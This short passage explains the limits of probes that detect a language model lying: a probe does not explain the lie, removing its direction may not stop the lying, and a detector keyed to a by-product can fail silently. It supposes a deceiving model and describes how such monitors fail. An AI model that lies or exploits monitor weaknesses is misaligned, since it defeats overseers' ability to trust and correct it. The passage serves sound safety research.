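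Such a probe does not explain why the model lied, and removing the direction it uses from the model might not stop the lying. A detector that relies on a by-product of the behaviour can also fail without warning if the by-product disappears. Developers therefore need to keep testing the detector on fresh examples, including new kinds of lies or harmful requests.
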